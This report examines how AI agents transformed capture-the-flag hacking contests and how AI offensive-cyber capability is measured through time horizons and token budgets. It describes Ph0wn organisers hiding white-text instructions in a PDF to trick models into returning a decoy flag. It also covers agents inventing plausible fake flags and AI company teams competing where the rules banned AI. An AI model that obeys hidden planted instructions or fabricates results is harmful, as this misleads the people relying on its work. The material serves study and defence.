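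Hack The Box warns against causal readings, listing changes in the challenges, the competitors, their preparation and their tools. It doesn't entirely follow its own advice. It describes the mix of difficulty as comparable across the years in one caption, but notes on the same page that the mix changed. It also makes a causal claim in a heading, that AI "amplified prepared teams". The company sells training for both people and agents.

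The same warning applies to the agent accounts. In 2026, 17 of the top 25 teams had an agent account, compared with 16 of the next 75 and 21 of all the teams ranked below 100th. Pogorelec concludes that the teams that least needed help were the ones that brought agents, though the agents may be part of the reason those teams ranked so high. Only 46 of the 93 agent accounts were active, and each of those submitted about three times as many flags as the average registered account. This comparison slightly favors the agents, because the average includes people who registered and never played.

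### BSidesSF

BSidesSF changed even more abruptly. CTFtime's *BSidesSF 2024 CTF* (2024) lists the top three teams with 23,631, 17,736 and 14,630 points. In 2025, according to Include Security, only the winner came close to solving everything. In 2026, 16 teams did, and every challenge had at least 25 solves.

The change extended well below the top teams. In 2024 the team in ninth place had 34% of the winner's points. In CTFtime's 2026 standings, 142 teams had at least that share. Dynamic scoring exaggerates the difference, because the leaders' advantage shrinks as more teams solve the hard challenges. But that happens only if more teams solve them, so the scoring rule can't fully explain the change.

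Include Security's player, on the $100 plan, finished 17th, just below the sixteen-way tie and 179 points short of the maximum. The player doesn't think the challenges were much easier than the year before, and describes tough binary exploitation challenges that almost certainly would have gone unsolved in 2025. Coding agents could solve everything except a few open-source research challenges.

### The case against the open scoreboard

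*The CTF scene is dead* (2026), an essay by the player Kabir, argues that open online contests no longer measure human skill cleanly. Kabir played for TheHackersCrew, and regularly finished in the top ten of major contests with them until the end of 2025. The argument follows the models:

1. When GPT-4 came out, one prompt could often solve a medium challenge. Hard challenges were mostly safe, so the time saved didn't decide contests.
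2. With Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Code, agents could solve almost every medium challenge and some hard ones. It became trivial to write a program that read the list of challenges and started an agent on each. A team could let it run for an hour and then work on whatever was left.
3. With GPT-5.5, agents could solve much of what a small organiser can produce, including challenges in Hack The Box's hardest class. Teams that could pay for more agents, running for longer, had an advantage that others couldn't make up.

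Kabir accepts that players have always used tools, but objects to a model doing the reasoning and writing the solution, leaving the player only to copy out the flag.

Debono, writing for the security firm OtterSec, reaches a similar conclusion from the way contests are scored. A Jeopardy challenge is either solved or not, so every team has the same maximum score. When agents bring many teams close to it, the remaining differences come mostly from luck and from how many tokens each team could afford. OtterSec develops the rCTF platform and is promoting new kinds of scoring on it, so it has some interest in finding fault with the old kind, but readers can check the reasoning for themselves.

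A little arithmetic shows how money could turn into flags. Suppose a single run of an agent has a 20% chance of solving a particular hard challenge. A team that can afford one run on each of ten such challenges will solve two on average. A team that can afford ten runs on each has a 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89% chance of solving any one of them, and will solve about nine. In practice the gain is smaller, since runs of the same model tend to fail in the same way. (This is a good reason to run several different models on each challenge, as the BSidesSF winner did.)

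"Pay to win" is a fair description of the competition among the leaders, but a poor one of the rest of the field. At BSidesSF, $100 was enough for nearly the maximum score but not for a place in the top ten. *CTFs and AI* (Apvrille, 2026) reports that less than 30% of the players who answered a survey after Ph0wn, a contest Apvrille helps organise, had a paid AI account. At Insomni'hack, a more competitive event, nearly all teams seemed to have one, though the teams Apvrille talked to had mostly borrowed it from work or a friend.

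### Skill at directing agents

Security Boulevard's *The Death of the CTF* (2026) argues that contests still test skill, but that competitors now compete to design the best system of agents rather than to be the best hacker, with people concentrating on the parts that need intuition and creativity.

Some evidence suggests that using AI well takes skill. On every challenge at Ph0wn, some teams reported that AI had helped and others that it hadn't. On one, a team reported a fully automatic solve while three others said AI had been no help. The difference could reflect skill, but it could also be luck or a better model. If a run succeeds a quarter of the time, one success among four teams is the expected result.

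The campus contest in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* gives better evidence, because the researchers had the chat logs. Lower-scoring teams handed the chatbot larger tasks as the contest went on, while higher-scoring teams handed it smaller ones. The higher-scoring teams seem to have used it to collect the easy points first and then done more of the thinking themselves, which makes sense because the chatbot fails on hard problems.

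The winner at BSidesSF also partly supports the reply. According to Veria Labs' *CTF Agent*, members of the top American team of 2024 and 2025 founded the company, so experts built its agent. But they built it in a weekend and then published the code. Kabir argues that most of what a team needs is now free to download or easy to have a model write, so the scoreboard isn't even a good measure of skill with AI.

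Kabir's main claim could be true even if the reply is right. If a high rank shows that a team is good at running agents, it no longer shows that anyone on the team can exploit a memory bug, which is the kind of skill employers had been inferring from it.

### The hardest challenges

The other reply is that hard contests still separate teams, which Kabir and Debono both accept in part. Under dynamic scoring, a challenge that agents can't solve keeps nearly all of its value, so a few such challenges can decide the ranking no matter how many easier ones agents solve. Paying for more runs doesn't help if no run has a chance of success.

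Evidence that Include Security published in April 2026 supports the reply. At the DEF CON finals in August 2025, teams solved two challenges with major help from AI but found it of little use on the others. Members of Organizers, a leading team that is now semi-retired, told the firm that AI still struggled with some hard challenges at top contests. These tend to involve poorly documented software or subjects with few published write-ups. But agents could apparently solve the cryptography challenges at hxp, another of the hardest contests, as early as December 2025.

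Later accounts are mixed. *ritsec 2026* (2026) discusses the qualifier that the team DiceGang ran that year. Its writer, a player who wrote about a third of the challenges for another contest, says almost all of their friends agreed that nobody could place well in the qualifier without letting models solve some of the challenges.

At the DEF CON qualifier in May, neither people nor agents could solve every challenge. CloudLabs UFSCar, a Brazilian team, describes one called "night-owl", a 20-second recording of radio signals from a fictional classroom quiz system. The team isolated 68 short tones and looked for student names and answers in them, as the story implied. When it ran out of ideas, it gave the problem to agents, which tried many decodings without success. Another team later published the solution, in which each tone stood for one character and most of the characters were junk.

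This challenge separated teams, but probably not by skill, since the Brazilians had done the signal processing correctly and missed an arbitrary guess. The Organizers players thought such "guessy" challenges were the most obvious way to stop AI, but that people don't enjoy them. Apvrille, however, thinks AI is usually better than people at guessing.

Organisers can still build challenges that resist agents if they work at it. *TISC @ DEF CON Singapore 2026 finals* (2026) is a player's account of an on-site final in April, where 50 people had six hours for five challenges. The organisers had worked hard to make these difficult for the latest Claude models, and meeting in person gave them options that an online contest doesn't have.

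By the autumn, ordinary challenges may not have been at all difficult for the better agents. *A Look Back on HFCTF 2026 and Where Are We Headed* (dax, 2026) reports that HFCTF, a large Canadian contest, gave its AI teams the same challenges as everyone else. Some of the AI teams complained that there were too few traps for their agents, while others found the existing traps annoying.

The hardest challenges still separated teams at a small number of contests in the first half of 2026. Most of the accounts are from before the summer, and stronger models have come out since. Kabir answers that elite finals have few places and that teams reach them through easier qualifiers, which agents can increasingly solve. A simpler problem with the reply is that the DEF CON qualifier allowed AI as long as people led the work, so its ranking separated teams that could all have been using it. That is a better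 result than a sixteen-way tie, but it doesn't measure human skill on its own.

### Open fields and the human baseline

Hack The Box's *Human Competition (Capture The Flag) Isn't Dead* (2026) argues that human competition is becoming the benchmark for the AI era. To serve as a benchmark, a competition has to provide a human baseline, the measured performance of people on the same tasks. An open contest in 2026 doesn't provide one, because nobody knows what share of the competitors are human.

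The error can be large. Suppose a thousand human teams enter a contest, and an agent would beat 900 of them. If 300 of those 900 teams then start using agents at least as good, the original agent falls from 101st place to 401st, or from the top 10% to the top 40%, although neither its skill nor the people's has changed. Someone reading the two results in order would conclude that people were catching up with AI.

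An agent's rank can also overstate its skill, because the agent will place higher without improving if the best human players leave. Kabir reports that TheHackersCrew and many other well-known teams now play with fewer people or not at all. Claw-stack's agents came 20th at BearcatCTF, but the scoreboard doesn't show whether they are better or worse than that rank suggests.

Asking players doesn't reliably show how much they use AI. Apvrille notes that contestants often say in public that they avoid AI or use it only for side questions, but an organiser walking round the room sees it on every screen. A separate human-only ranking would help if teams followed its rules, and players seem to want one. At HFCTF, twice as many signed up for the contest without AI as for the one with it.

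Researchers could use results from before 2023, when the teams were almost certainly human. But many of those challenges have had published solutions for years, so a model may have seen the answers. New challenges avoid that problem, but their scoreboards mix human and AI competitors.

First-solve times are affected as well as rankings. If the 2026 picoCTF times measured how long people need, a typical hard challenge would take a good human team five minutes.

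## Bans, separate scoreboards and new formats

After scoreboards like picoCTF's filled with ties, several organisers tried in 2026 to make their rankings reflect human skill again. Some banned AI and looked for teams that used it anyway. Others asked teams to declare how they played, held the contest in a room without internet, or changed the scoring so that AI would matter less.

### RITSEC's ban

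RITSEC, a student security club at the Rochester Institute of Technology, ran its online contest in early April with 36 challenges and around 800 teams. The rules banned using AI "to autonomously solve challenges". The contest's challenge lead, writing on sylvie.fyi (2026), explains that the organisers meant something stricter. Players could ask a chatbot to explain a general idea, such as a common type of website flaw, but could not give a model any challenge file or anything derived from one. The organisers therefore meant to ban pasting even one confusing function into a chatbot, though the written rule arguably allowed it if the player did the rest alone.

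The first signal was how quickly teams solved challenges. The challenge lead designed several that would take a competent person 20 to 30 minutes and a model almost no time. In one, a web page's style sheet, which normally sets fonts and colours, simulated a computer processor. Players had to notice this, extract the program the processor was running, work out what it did and solve the resulting equations. Many teams seemed to do this within ten minutes.

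Another challenge calculated each character of the flag as the remainder when a tower of powers is divided by 256. A tower of four 3s, 3^(3^(3^3)), already has more than three trillion digits, so calculating it directly is impractical. But the remainders of the powers of 3 repeat in a cycle of 64, so a player only needs to find where the exponent falls in that cycle. A model finds this trick immediately, but a good player needs time to understand the calculation and spot it.

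The RITSEC organisers measured the time between a team submitting its "welcome flag", a free flag that teams submit at the start, and solving one of these challenges. They also required teams to submit each flag as soon as they found it, so that no team could explain a burst of solves by saying it had been saving them up. The organisers used speed to choose which teams to question but disqualified no one on speed alone, which seems right, since the best human teams are also fast.

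Questioning meant asking a team to explain how it had solved a challenge. Teams that had solved it themselves were happy to explain, and often had opinions about the challenge. But most of the teams that RITSEC questioned sent perfectly formatted documents and scripts containing a chatbot's typical status messages. The organisers disqualified a team on its explanation alone only if AI had blatantly written it. Explanations are better evidence than speed, because somebody who has spent half an hour on a problem can describe it in detail. They can still mislead, since a player can have a model explain its solution and retell it in their own words, and an honest player with weak English might let a chatbot write the explanation. Security people also put "[+]", one of the signs that RITSEC noticed, in front of their status messages long before chatbots existed.

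Most of the disqualifications came from invented flags. An agent that can't solve the sticker shop but knows that flags look like `flag{...}` may guess something plausible, such as `flag{never_trust_the_client}`, and a careless player submits it. Honest teams submit wrong flags too, but usually because of a typo or because they pasted the wrong thing. They rarely have a reason to submit a fluent phrase that appears nowhere in the challenge. RITSEC considered invented flags so obvious that it disqualified teams first and asked questions only if they appealed.

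An invented flag is strong evidence that someone on the team gave that challenge to a model and didn't check the answer. It doesn't show how the team got its other flags. Teams that check their agents' answers before submitting them don't leave this evidence, so the teams that stay on the scoreboard may include those best at using AI.

RITSEC decided against hiding instructions in its challenges to mislead models, because it thought any competent agent would ignore them. Organisers of Ph0wn, a French contest, tried it. *Chain of Thought F***s everybody*, by Apvrille and Cauquil, describes instructions written in white text in a PDF, where a person would see only a blank space. A model that followed them would return a decoy flag worth "0 points, only shame". The trick fooled models in December 2025, but Apvrille and Cauquil say they never meant it to stop the more advanced agents.

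### Who RITSEC caught

RITSEC disqualified a little over 100 teams, about one in eight, but its organisers only had time to check the top of the scoreboard. During the contest, the challenge lead reviewed the top 15 to 20 teams every few hours, and afterwards checked roughly the top 50, the top ten academic teams and the top five from RIT. There were more disqualifications than places to check, presumably because each one moved another team up. The challenge lead is confident that checking everyone would have led to many more. A place below the top of the final scoreboard is therefore hardly any evidence that a team was human-only.

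The organisers disqualified well-known teams most often. Of the 50 teams that led CTFtime's ratings at the time, 36 entered and 28 were disqualified. Either most leading teams now use AI even where the rules forbid it, or the organisers' methods wrongly pick out strong teams. The first explanation is much more likely, given how many of the disqualified teams had submitted invented flags, but the organisers may have wrongly disqualified a few strong teams.

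About twenty of the roughly 100 disqualified teams appealed, and RITSEC reversed one disqualification. At least one was therefore wrong, but the appeals don't show how many others were. Some innocent teams might not have bothered to appeal, and the same organisers judged the appeals, so they could easily have repeated a mistake. The appeals also revealed that some teams hadn't read the rules, and that on others a few members had used AI and lied to their teammates about it.

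According to the challenge lead, employees of two AI companies had also entered teams on their companies' behalf. One team, jeanclaude, was apparently run by Anthropic staff. The other belonged to the Chinese company Z.ai, and identified itself when it asked RITSEC to lift its ban. The challenge lead accepts that companies will test models on the challenges privately, but objects to them submitting flags in competition with people when the contest forbids it. According to sylvie.fyi, someone at Anthropic acknowledged the complaint and said the company was adding guardrails to prevent a repeat.

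Players disagreed sharply about the ban. In the vote that sets the event's weight, most comments on CTFtime (2026) came with a score of either 1 or 72. Supporters praised the effort to find automated teams. Critics complained of "vague and inadequate rules" and "vibe banning", and some accused the organisers of voting for their own event. RITSEC received 54.11 of a possible 72.96, although one voter noted that the banned teams could not vote.

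### BYUCTF's 65 bans

BYUCTF, run by students at Brigham Young University, also banned AI in 2026. One organiser describes the result in camel4.dev's *We Had to Ban 65 Teams to Get a Top 10 Leaderboard* (2026). The organisers banned the first 21 teams, and seven more before finding two clean ones. They had to check 75 teams to get a clean top ten, and banned the other 65. The organiser had expected to ban five to seven of the top 25. The results were published days late. BYUCTF had disqualified very few teams the year before, though the organiser admits this might be because nobody was looking.

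BYUCTF does not say how many of the 65 teams had used AI. AI use was often "pretty hard to prove", and the organisers left that judgement to the challenge writers. The most common cheating they detected was players registering a second team to get more guesses in open-source research challenges. These challenges limit the number of answers a team can submit, since players could otherwise guess their way through a list of places or names.

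The organiser also says that the vast majority of banned teams lost their place because of a single member, so BYUCTF didn't publish their names. Banning a whole team for one member's cheating affects large teams most. If each player has a 10% chance of cheating, the chance of a team including at least one cheat is 10% for a solo player, 41% for a team of five and 65% for a team of ten. A list of banned teams therefore exaggerates the number of players who cheat, and the top ten after bans probably contains more small teams than it would have if nobody had cheated.

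### How mistakes distort a human-only ranking

Both contests could have missed a team that used AI or banned one that hadn't. A hypothetical example shows how these mistakes affect a ranking intended as a human baseline.

Suppose 100 teams enter a contest that bans AI. Thirty use it anyway and take the first 30 places. A researcher privately gives the same challenges to another agent, which beats all but four of the 70 human teams, so its true place among the humans is 5th. The organisers investigate everyone and catch 24 of the 30 AI teams. They also wrongly ban two of the four human teams that beat the agent, because the best human teams are fast and so look the most suspicious.

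The organisers were right about 24 of their 26 bans, but AI teams still hold the first six places on the scoreboard meant for humans only. The agent's score would put it 9th there. The table shows where the agent would have placed if the organisers had only banned human teams by mistake, only missed AI teams, or made neither mistake.

| | Organisers ban no honest team | Organisers ban two of the best honest teams |
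|---|---|---|
| Organisers catch all 30 AI teams | 5th | 3rd |
| Organisers miss six AI teams | 11th | 9th |

The AI teams the organisers missed make the agent look worse than it is, and the false accusations make it look better. If the organisers had missed two AI teams instead of six, the errors would have cancelled out and the agent would have come 5th, its correct place, even though two of the four teams above it were using AI.

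The share of bans that are wrong also depends on how many teams cheat. These organisers catch 80% of AI teams and wrongly ban about 3% of honest ones. If only five of the 100 teams used AI, the same methods would catch four of them and ban about three honest teams, so roughly two in five bans would be wrong. If strict enforcement deterred cheating, a larger share of the remaining bans would therefore be wrong.

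### Asking teams to declare themselves

KalmarCTF, held a week before RITSEC's contest, gave a separate scoreboard to teams that declared they made little use of language models. It relied on teams to police themselves, but the scoreboard carried no prizes, so they had little reason to lie. On CTFtime, several voters praised the separate scoreboard, and the event received 74 of a possible 74.955, though many voters were mainly praising the challenges.

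UMassCTF did something similar with its "Old Fashioned" division, which had a separate scoreboard and no prizes. Its rules encouraged players to ask chatbots questions and have them write and debug scripts, so by the usual definitions these were AI-assisted teams, not human-only ones. The only thing the rules prohibited was handing a challenge to an agent and getting back the flag "with no meaningful human involvement". KalmarCTF's standard of "low" AI use is also vaguer than a rule against any use.

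A voluntary scoreboard can compare teams that say they played by roughly the same rules. Removing the prizes makes their claims more believable, but it probably also leads some of the strongest teams to choose the other board, so an agent would rank higher than it would against the full field.

HFCTF, the Canadian contest, had two scoreboards in 2026 and drew under 250 people on site. Its team lead, dax, says that players in the contest without AI no longer felt obliged to use agents to keep up. But volunteers had to act as the "AI police", and some were uncomfortable questioning a team that might be cheating. Players were also unsure what the rules meant by giving "artifacts of a challenge" to AI tools, a point on which RITSEC's rules were also vague.

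*CTFs and AI* reports that 80% of respondents to a feedback form at Ph0wn held no grudge against AI. About 30% just wanted to win, with or without it, and only 20% had a complaint. This survey and HFCTF's mostly reached people who liked the event enough to attend and reply, so neither establishes what players in general prefer.

### Taking the contest offline

LakeCTF chose a total ban on AI because partial bans are harder to define and may not last. Its organisers considered allowing only free models, or allowing chatbots but not agents, and concluded that free models might soon be able to solve challenges by themselves. They say they won't enforce the ban. A determined player could always run a model on their own computer, and the organisers think that letting people use their own machines is worth that risk.

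Its final took place in person, an advantage that RITSEC and BYUCTF lacked. According to EPFL (2026), ten teams with 80 players in total spent eight hours on roughly 20 challenges. The winning team, pls carry :3, scored 1,843 points, the runner-up 1,829 and the last team 657. One of the contest's founders said the players had been surprisingly positive about the ban, and that it had made the differences in skill and preparation between teams visible again. The spread of scores fits that, though hard challenges would also have produced one. Some points came from activities unrelated to security, such as playing Mortal Kombat and using string to fish a plastic duck out of a paddling pool.

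The Russian security company BI.ZONE went further in the final of CTFZone that August. Xakep's *BI.ZONE провела финал CTFZone 2026 в новом формате* (2026), a sponsored report, describes ten teams working for eight hours with no internet and no language models. Offline, players can't reach the strongest models and could at most run a much weaker one on a laptop. This is probably the best guarantee any organiser gave in 2026 that people had found the flags.

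The guarantee covers very few teams, though, and they are the best ones, so their scores are a poor guide to how an ordinary player would do. Cutting off the internet also takes away the manuals and web searches that people use in normal contests and at work. The resulting baseline is for people working from memory, and would understate what they could do with their usual references.

### Changing what earns points

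Other organisers tried to make rankings useful even when teams use AI. Debono, of OtterSec, describes several stopgaps, including the steeper scoring curve that KalmarCTF and LakeCTF use, which widens the gap between a challenge's highest and lowest value. Suppose nearly every team uses agents to solve the same 20 challenges, while one human team solves five of those and a hard one that no other team solves. If values run from 500 down to 50, the teams using agents each score 20 × 50 = 1,000 and the human team loses with 500 + 5 × 50 = 750. If values run from 1,000 down to 10, the teams using agents each score 200 and the human team wins with 1,050.

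The steeper curve works only while agents can't solve every challenge, and Debono expects it to be hard to sustain as models improve. The curve also makes the ranking depend on very few challenges. If the deciding one needs a lucky guess, like the radio recording at the DEF CON qualifier, luck affects the ranking more than before. An online contest in June advertised challenges that would resist agents, but its organisers conceded in their CTFtime (2026) listing that AI might still solve them.

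Another of Debono's stopgaps is live solving without AI, in which players share their screens and the fastest wins. Watching players reason as they work is better evidence than an explanation written afterwards. But only a few people can play at a time, challenges have to be short enough to watch, and a shared screen doesn't show a second computer, so the method works best on a stage.

Debono regards attack-defence and king of the hill contests as only a partial remedy for all-or-nothing scoring. King of the hill often adds up points over the whole contest, which favours teams that start scoring early. For example, a team with a mediocre bot that earns 5 points a round for 100 rounds finishes on 500. A team that takes 60 rounds to build a better bot, then earns 10 points in each of the remaining 40, finishes on 400. If only each team's best 40 rounds counted, the second team would win by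 400 to 200.

HFCTF players complained that king of the hill tied up one team member for the whole event. HFCTF also gave points for first solves, which some players thought unfair because, with 139 challenges, the points often went to whoever opened the right challenge first. rCTF's *Things we will not implement* rejects first-solve bonuses because they reward a team's time zone and size as well as its skill. Most HFCTF players preferred the ordinary Jeopardy format.

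In June 2026, OtterSec ran its own experiment, a reverse-engineering challenge in the form of a shooting game called minions-in-16k. Teams figured out how the game and its network messages worked, then wrote cheats and bots to win matches against other teams. There was no single flaw to find, and teams could win more matches by continuing to improve their bots. One player noticed a weakness in a rival team's bot and beat it by camping above it. Debono accepts that players will use AI for this, and wants challenges with so many variables that people still win by noticing something other teams have missed even with AI.

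The contest platform needs a different kind of challenge for this, which rCTF's *Scoring* documentation calls "dynamic". The term doesn't refer here to challenges whose value falls as more teams solve them. A separate program sends the platform each team's current points, which can rise or fall, and the platform doesn't accept flags for the challenge. This prevents teams from sharing flags, but it also means organisers can't detect AI by looking for invented ones.

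Debono, who wrote the challenge, reports that the leaderboard measured each team's effort well and that teams took different approaches, but gives no figures. Debono also admits substantial faults. It isn't clear how to build something similar for web, cryptography or binary exploitation challenges, and the game rewarded "metagaming", which here means planning around the opponents and the scoring instead of solving the security problem. Models are also very good at making small improvements to anything with a measurable score, which is why Debono has given up on contests to write the shortest possible program. A bot's match results are also a measurable score, although its opponents keep changing.

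Match results also make poor baselines because, like attack-defence scores, they depend on who else competes. OtterSec still plans an on-site contest of this kind, The Last CTF, in Pittsburgh in February 2027. Teams qualify by building a retro-themed game, and the finalists will play each other's games.

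## Test suites that use human solving time as the yardstick

Contest ranks and match results depend on who else is competing. Researchers can remove that influence by testing AI models offline on a suite, a fixed set of challenges that each model attempts alone in the same environment. The resulting solve rate gives little idea on its own of how a model compares with people, because solving 60% could be excellent on one suite and poor on another.

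The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which commissioned RAND's trial, sorts its own suite of 96 tasks by the experience they call for. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses 70 of them. Of these, 18 suit people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suit people with one to three years in security, 19 suit those with three to ten years, and 8 suit those with more than ten.

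Human solving time gives a finer scale than four levels, and its unit needs no explanation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, developed a method that uses human time as the scale for software tasks, and several groups have applied it to hacking since 2025.

### From solve rates to a time horizon

The method uses how long a person takes on each task and whether the model solved it. Models tend to solve fewer of the tasks that take people longer. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%.

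The curve comes from item response theory, which exam designers use to separate a student's ability from a question's difficulty. Peters (2025) gives its simplest form:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − β)))

Here θ is the model's ability, β is the task's difficulty, and a is the slope, which sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get harder. When ability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and that chance is 50%.

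METR's key step was to let human time stand for difficulty, on a logarithmic scale. Let t be the human time for a task and h the length of task that the model solves half the time. Then β = ln t and θ = ln h, and the formula simplifies to

odds of success = P ÷ (1 − P) = (h ÷ t)^a

Odds of 3 mean three successes for every failure, or a 75% chance. With a slope of 1, a task that takes people twice as long has half the odds of success.

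Suppose a model attempts 20 tasks that take people one hour and 20 that take nine hours. It solves 15 of the one-hour tasks, which is odds of 3, and five of the nine-hour tasks, which is odds of 1/3. The tasks became nine times as long and the odds fell by a factor of nine, so the slope is 1. A three-hour task has a third of the odds of a one-hour task, which makes them exactly 1, so the 50% horizon is three hours. (Real suites have tasks of many lengths, and no curve passes through every point. Researchers use logistic regression, which finds the values of h and a that make the observed successes and failures most probable.)

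To find the same model's horizon at 80%, start from the odds. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4, four times the odds at three hours. With a slope of 1, the task must therefore be a quarter as long, or 45 minutes. The general rule for a success rate p is

horizon at p = h × ((1 − p) ÷ p)^(1/a)

The slope matters a great deal. These three hypothetical models all have a 50% horizon of three hours.

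| Slope | 80% horizon | Chance of solving a nine-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11 minutes | 37% |
| 1 | 45 minutes | 25% |
| 2 | 90 minutes | 10% |

A headline such as "AI can now do three-hour hacking tasks" invites two misreadings. The first is that the model reliably solves such tasks, when it fails half of them and, with a slope of 1, a quarter of the one-hour tasks. The second is that the model works for three hours. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) points out that a horizon isn't how long an agent can work unattended. Three hours is how long the tasks take a person, and the model may need ten minutes or two days.

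Human solving time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. RITSEC's organisers relied on this mismatch when they wrote challenges that would take a competent person half an hour and a model almost no time. Models would have a long time horizon on a suite full of such challenges and a short one on a suite full of challenges like the pigeon packets.

The range of task lengths in a suite also affects the measured horizon. *Think Fast* (2026) calculated separate horizons on many benchmarks for models answering without written reasoning. Most of a model's results were within about a factor of ten of its overall horizon, but benchmarks with longer tasks tended to produce longer horizons. Two suites can therefore give the same model noticeably different horizons even if the human times in both are accurate.

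### Whose time counts

The formula uses human time only as a ratio, t ÷ h, so if every human time in a suite tripled, a model with the same successes would have a horizon three times as long. A model therefore looks more capable when the people timed are slower.

Published suites record human solving time as the best team's time in a contest, the time a typical professional needs, or the time between someone first opening a challenge and solving it, breaks included. For one challenge, these could be 20 minutes, an hour, and 48 hours. If every task had the same gap, a suite that used the time from opening to solution would give models a time horizon 144 times as long as a suite that used the best team's time.

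Cybench, a 2024 suite built from contest challenges, uses first-solve times, meaning how long the first team took to solve each challenge. Contests had already recorded these, so nobody had to pay experts, and Peters calls them the only well-grounded human times among the five benchmarks in his study. In one Cybench task, a player has to find two inputs that collide in a particular way, so that a server mistakes one for the other and grants administrator access. The first team to solve it took about 7.5 hours, and the first to solve the hardest task took about 25 hours.

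A first-solve time is the fastest team's time, so it is usually shorter than a typical expert would need, and using it tends to underestimate a model's horizon. The time also includes any delay before that team started on the challenge, as it did at picoCTF, which has the opposite effect. This delay probably matters most for the hardest challenges, which few teams start on immediately. Cybench is now mainly of historical interest. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 solved about 82% of a subset of it with one attempt per task (Peters 2025, *extending cyber task horizons*).

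Palisade used a more typical solver as its yardstick. Petrov and Volkov's one-hour estimate for agents in March 2025 refers to an hour of work by a median contest participant. This should give a longer horizon than using the fastest team's time would, but the result depends on who enters. Median times are also hard to interpret for difficult challenges, because only people who finish have a solving time. If 100 people try a challenge and the ten who solve it take a median of two hours, the typical person among the 100 would have needed much longer.

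AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a suite for which AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. These times are closer to a working professional's than anything a contest records, but they could be too high or too low. For example, AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", which takes 32 steps to take over. A paper from early 2026 gave an estimate of 14 hours for a human expert, but by April AISI was giving 20 hours for the same network. If the estimates for every task in a suite rose by the same proportion, models' horizons would rise by 43% with no improvement in the models.

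Lyptus Research, an Australian nonprofit that Peters helped to set up, had ten offensive-security professionals calibrate its human times. Its call for participants, *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons*, offered tasks matched to each person's skills. A specialist in memory bugs will exploit one faster than a general penetration tester would, so matching probably makes the human times, and the models' horizons, somewhat shorter. The human evidence for any particular task is also thin, because each professional would have to complete about 29 of the suite's 291 tasks for every task to be timed just once.

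AIRTBench, a 2025 suite about attacking AI systems, compares models with people using the time that passed before people submitted the flag. This calendar time includes nights, jobs and whole days when nobody looked at the challenge. It therefore exaggerates how slow people are, especially on hard challenges, which they are more likely to put down and come back to. It can show how long a challenge tended to stay unsolved, but a claim such as "the model was a thousand times faster" would mostly reflect people's schedules.

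| Yardstick | Whose time | Likely effect on the machine's result |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | The fastest team, from release | Too low, except perhaps on the hardest tasks |
| Palisade | The median contest participant | Higher than against experts, and dependent on the field |
| AISI | Experts, some timed and the rest estimated | Could be too low or too high |
| Lyptus Research | Ten professionals, matched to tasks | Probably a little too low |
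| AIRTBench | Calendar time until the flag | Far too high |

### Six minutes or an hour

In July 2025, *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) applied METR's method to five benchmarks and found that the best models had a 50% horizon of six minutes, compared with the hour or so METR had found for software tasks. Peters, a software engineer, estimated many of the human solving times with help from an AI model, using Cybench's first-solve times as the main reference for the other contest challenges. When a reader objected that these were the fastest teams' times, Peters agreed that this could explain much of the difference.

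The later Lyptus study used professionals, more benchmarks and larger budgets. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 452* that the study found 50% horizons of 3.1 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and 3.2 hours for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, and that the horizon had doubled every 5.7 months among models released since 2024. Extrapolating that trend back from February 2026 to April 2025, when Peters's best-performing model came out, gives a horizon of just under an hour. This is probably a bit high, because the two newest models were above the trend line, but it is still several times Peters's six minutes.

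The change of yardstick can't explain all of that difference. Peters had also allowed each model one attempt and at most 25 commands per task, or 15 on the easier contest challenges, far fewer commands than a person types in seven hours on a challenge.

If the human solving times are wrong by the same factor for every task, the error cancels out of the doubling time. Doubling times are therefore more reliable than horizons, but they are still distorted when the error varies with task length, as it often does. Peters found a doubling time of about five months for models since 2019, and Lyptus found 9.8 months over the same years.

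| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Peters, models since 2019 | 5 months | 5.3 times |
| Lyptus, models since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus, models since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| AISI, as of November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, models from late 2024 to February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| METR's software tasks since late 2024, as calculated by AISI | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

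The estimates all show fast progress, and those that cover more than one period show it speeding up. They differ too much to be of much use for forecasting. Over two years, a horizon that doubles every 4.7 months grows to 34 times its length, and one that doubles every 5.7 months grows to 19 times.

### How much a model may spend

Lyptus gave models a budget of two million tokens per task. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that when Lyptus raised the budget to ten million for GPT-5.3 Codex, the model's time horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. At Lyptus's recent doubling time, that increase equals about ten months of progress.

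Some of the gain in a test like this can come from retrying failed tasks. If testers repeat only the tasks a model failed, a model with a 50% chance of solving each task will go from 50% to 75% on average, even if the budget stays the same. Suites also have few tasks that take people ten hours or more, so an estimated horizon of 10.5 hours depends more on the assumed shape of the curve than an estimate of three hours does. Still, budget also had a large effect in other tests.

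AISI and Irregular, a company that tests models' security skills, ran some of their private tasks with far larger token limits than usual. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when it raised the limit from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Each doubling of the limit raised the solve rate by roughly the same number of percentage points.

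That relationship helps a tester on a small budget but makes it hard to find a model's limit. AISI gives the example of a model that solves 5% of tasks with two million tokens and 30% with 50 million. The larger budget is 25 times the smaller, or 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points. If the pattern continued, reaching 50% would take another 3.7 doublings, or about 650 million tokens per attempt.

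Raising the token budget eventually stops being worth the money. Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Suppose a model solves a task in 2% of attempts that cost $1 each, 40% of attempts that cost $10, and 50% of attempts that cost $50. The cost per success is $50, $25, and $100, respectively. The $10 budget is the best value, although the $50 budget has the highest success rate.

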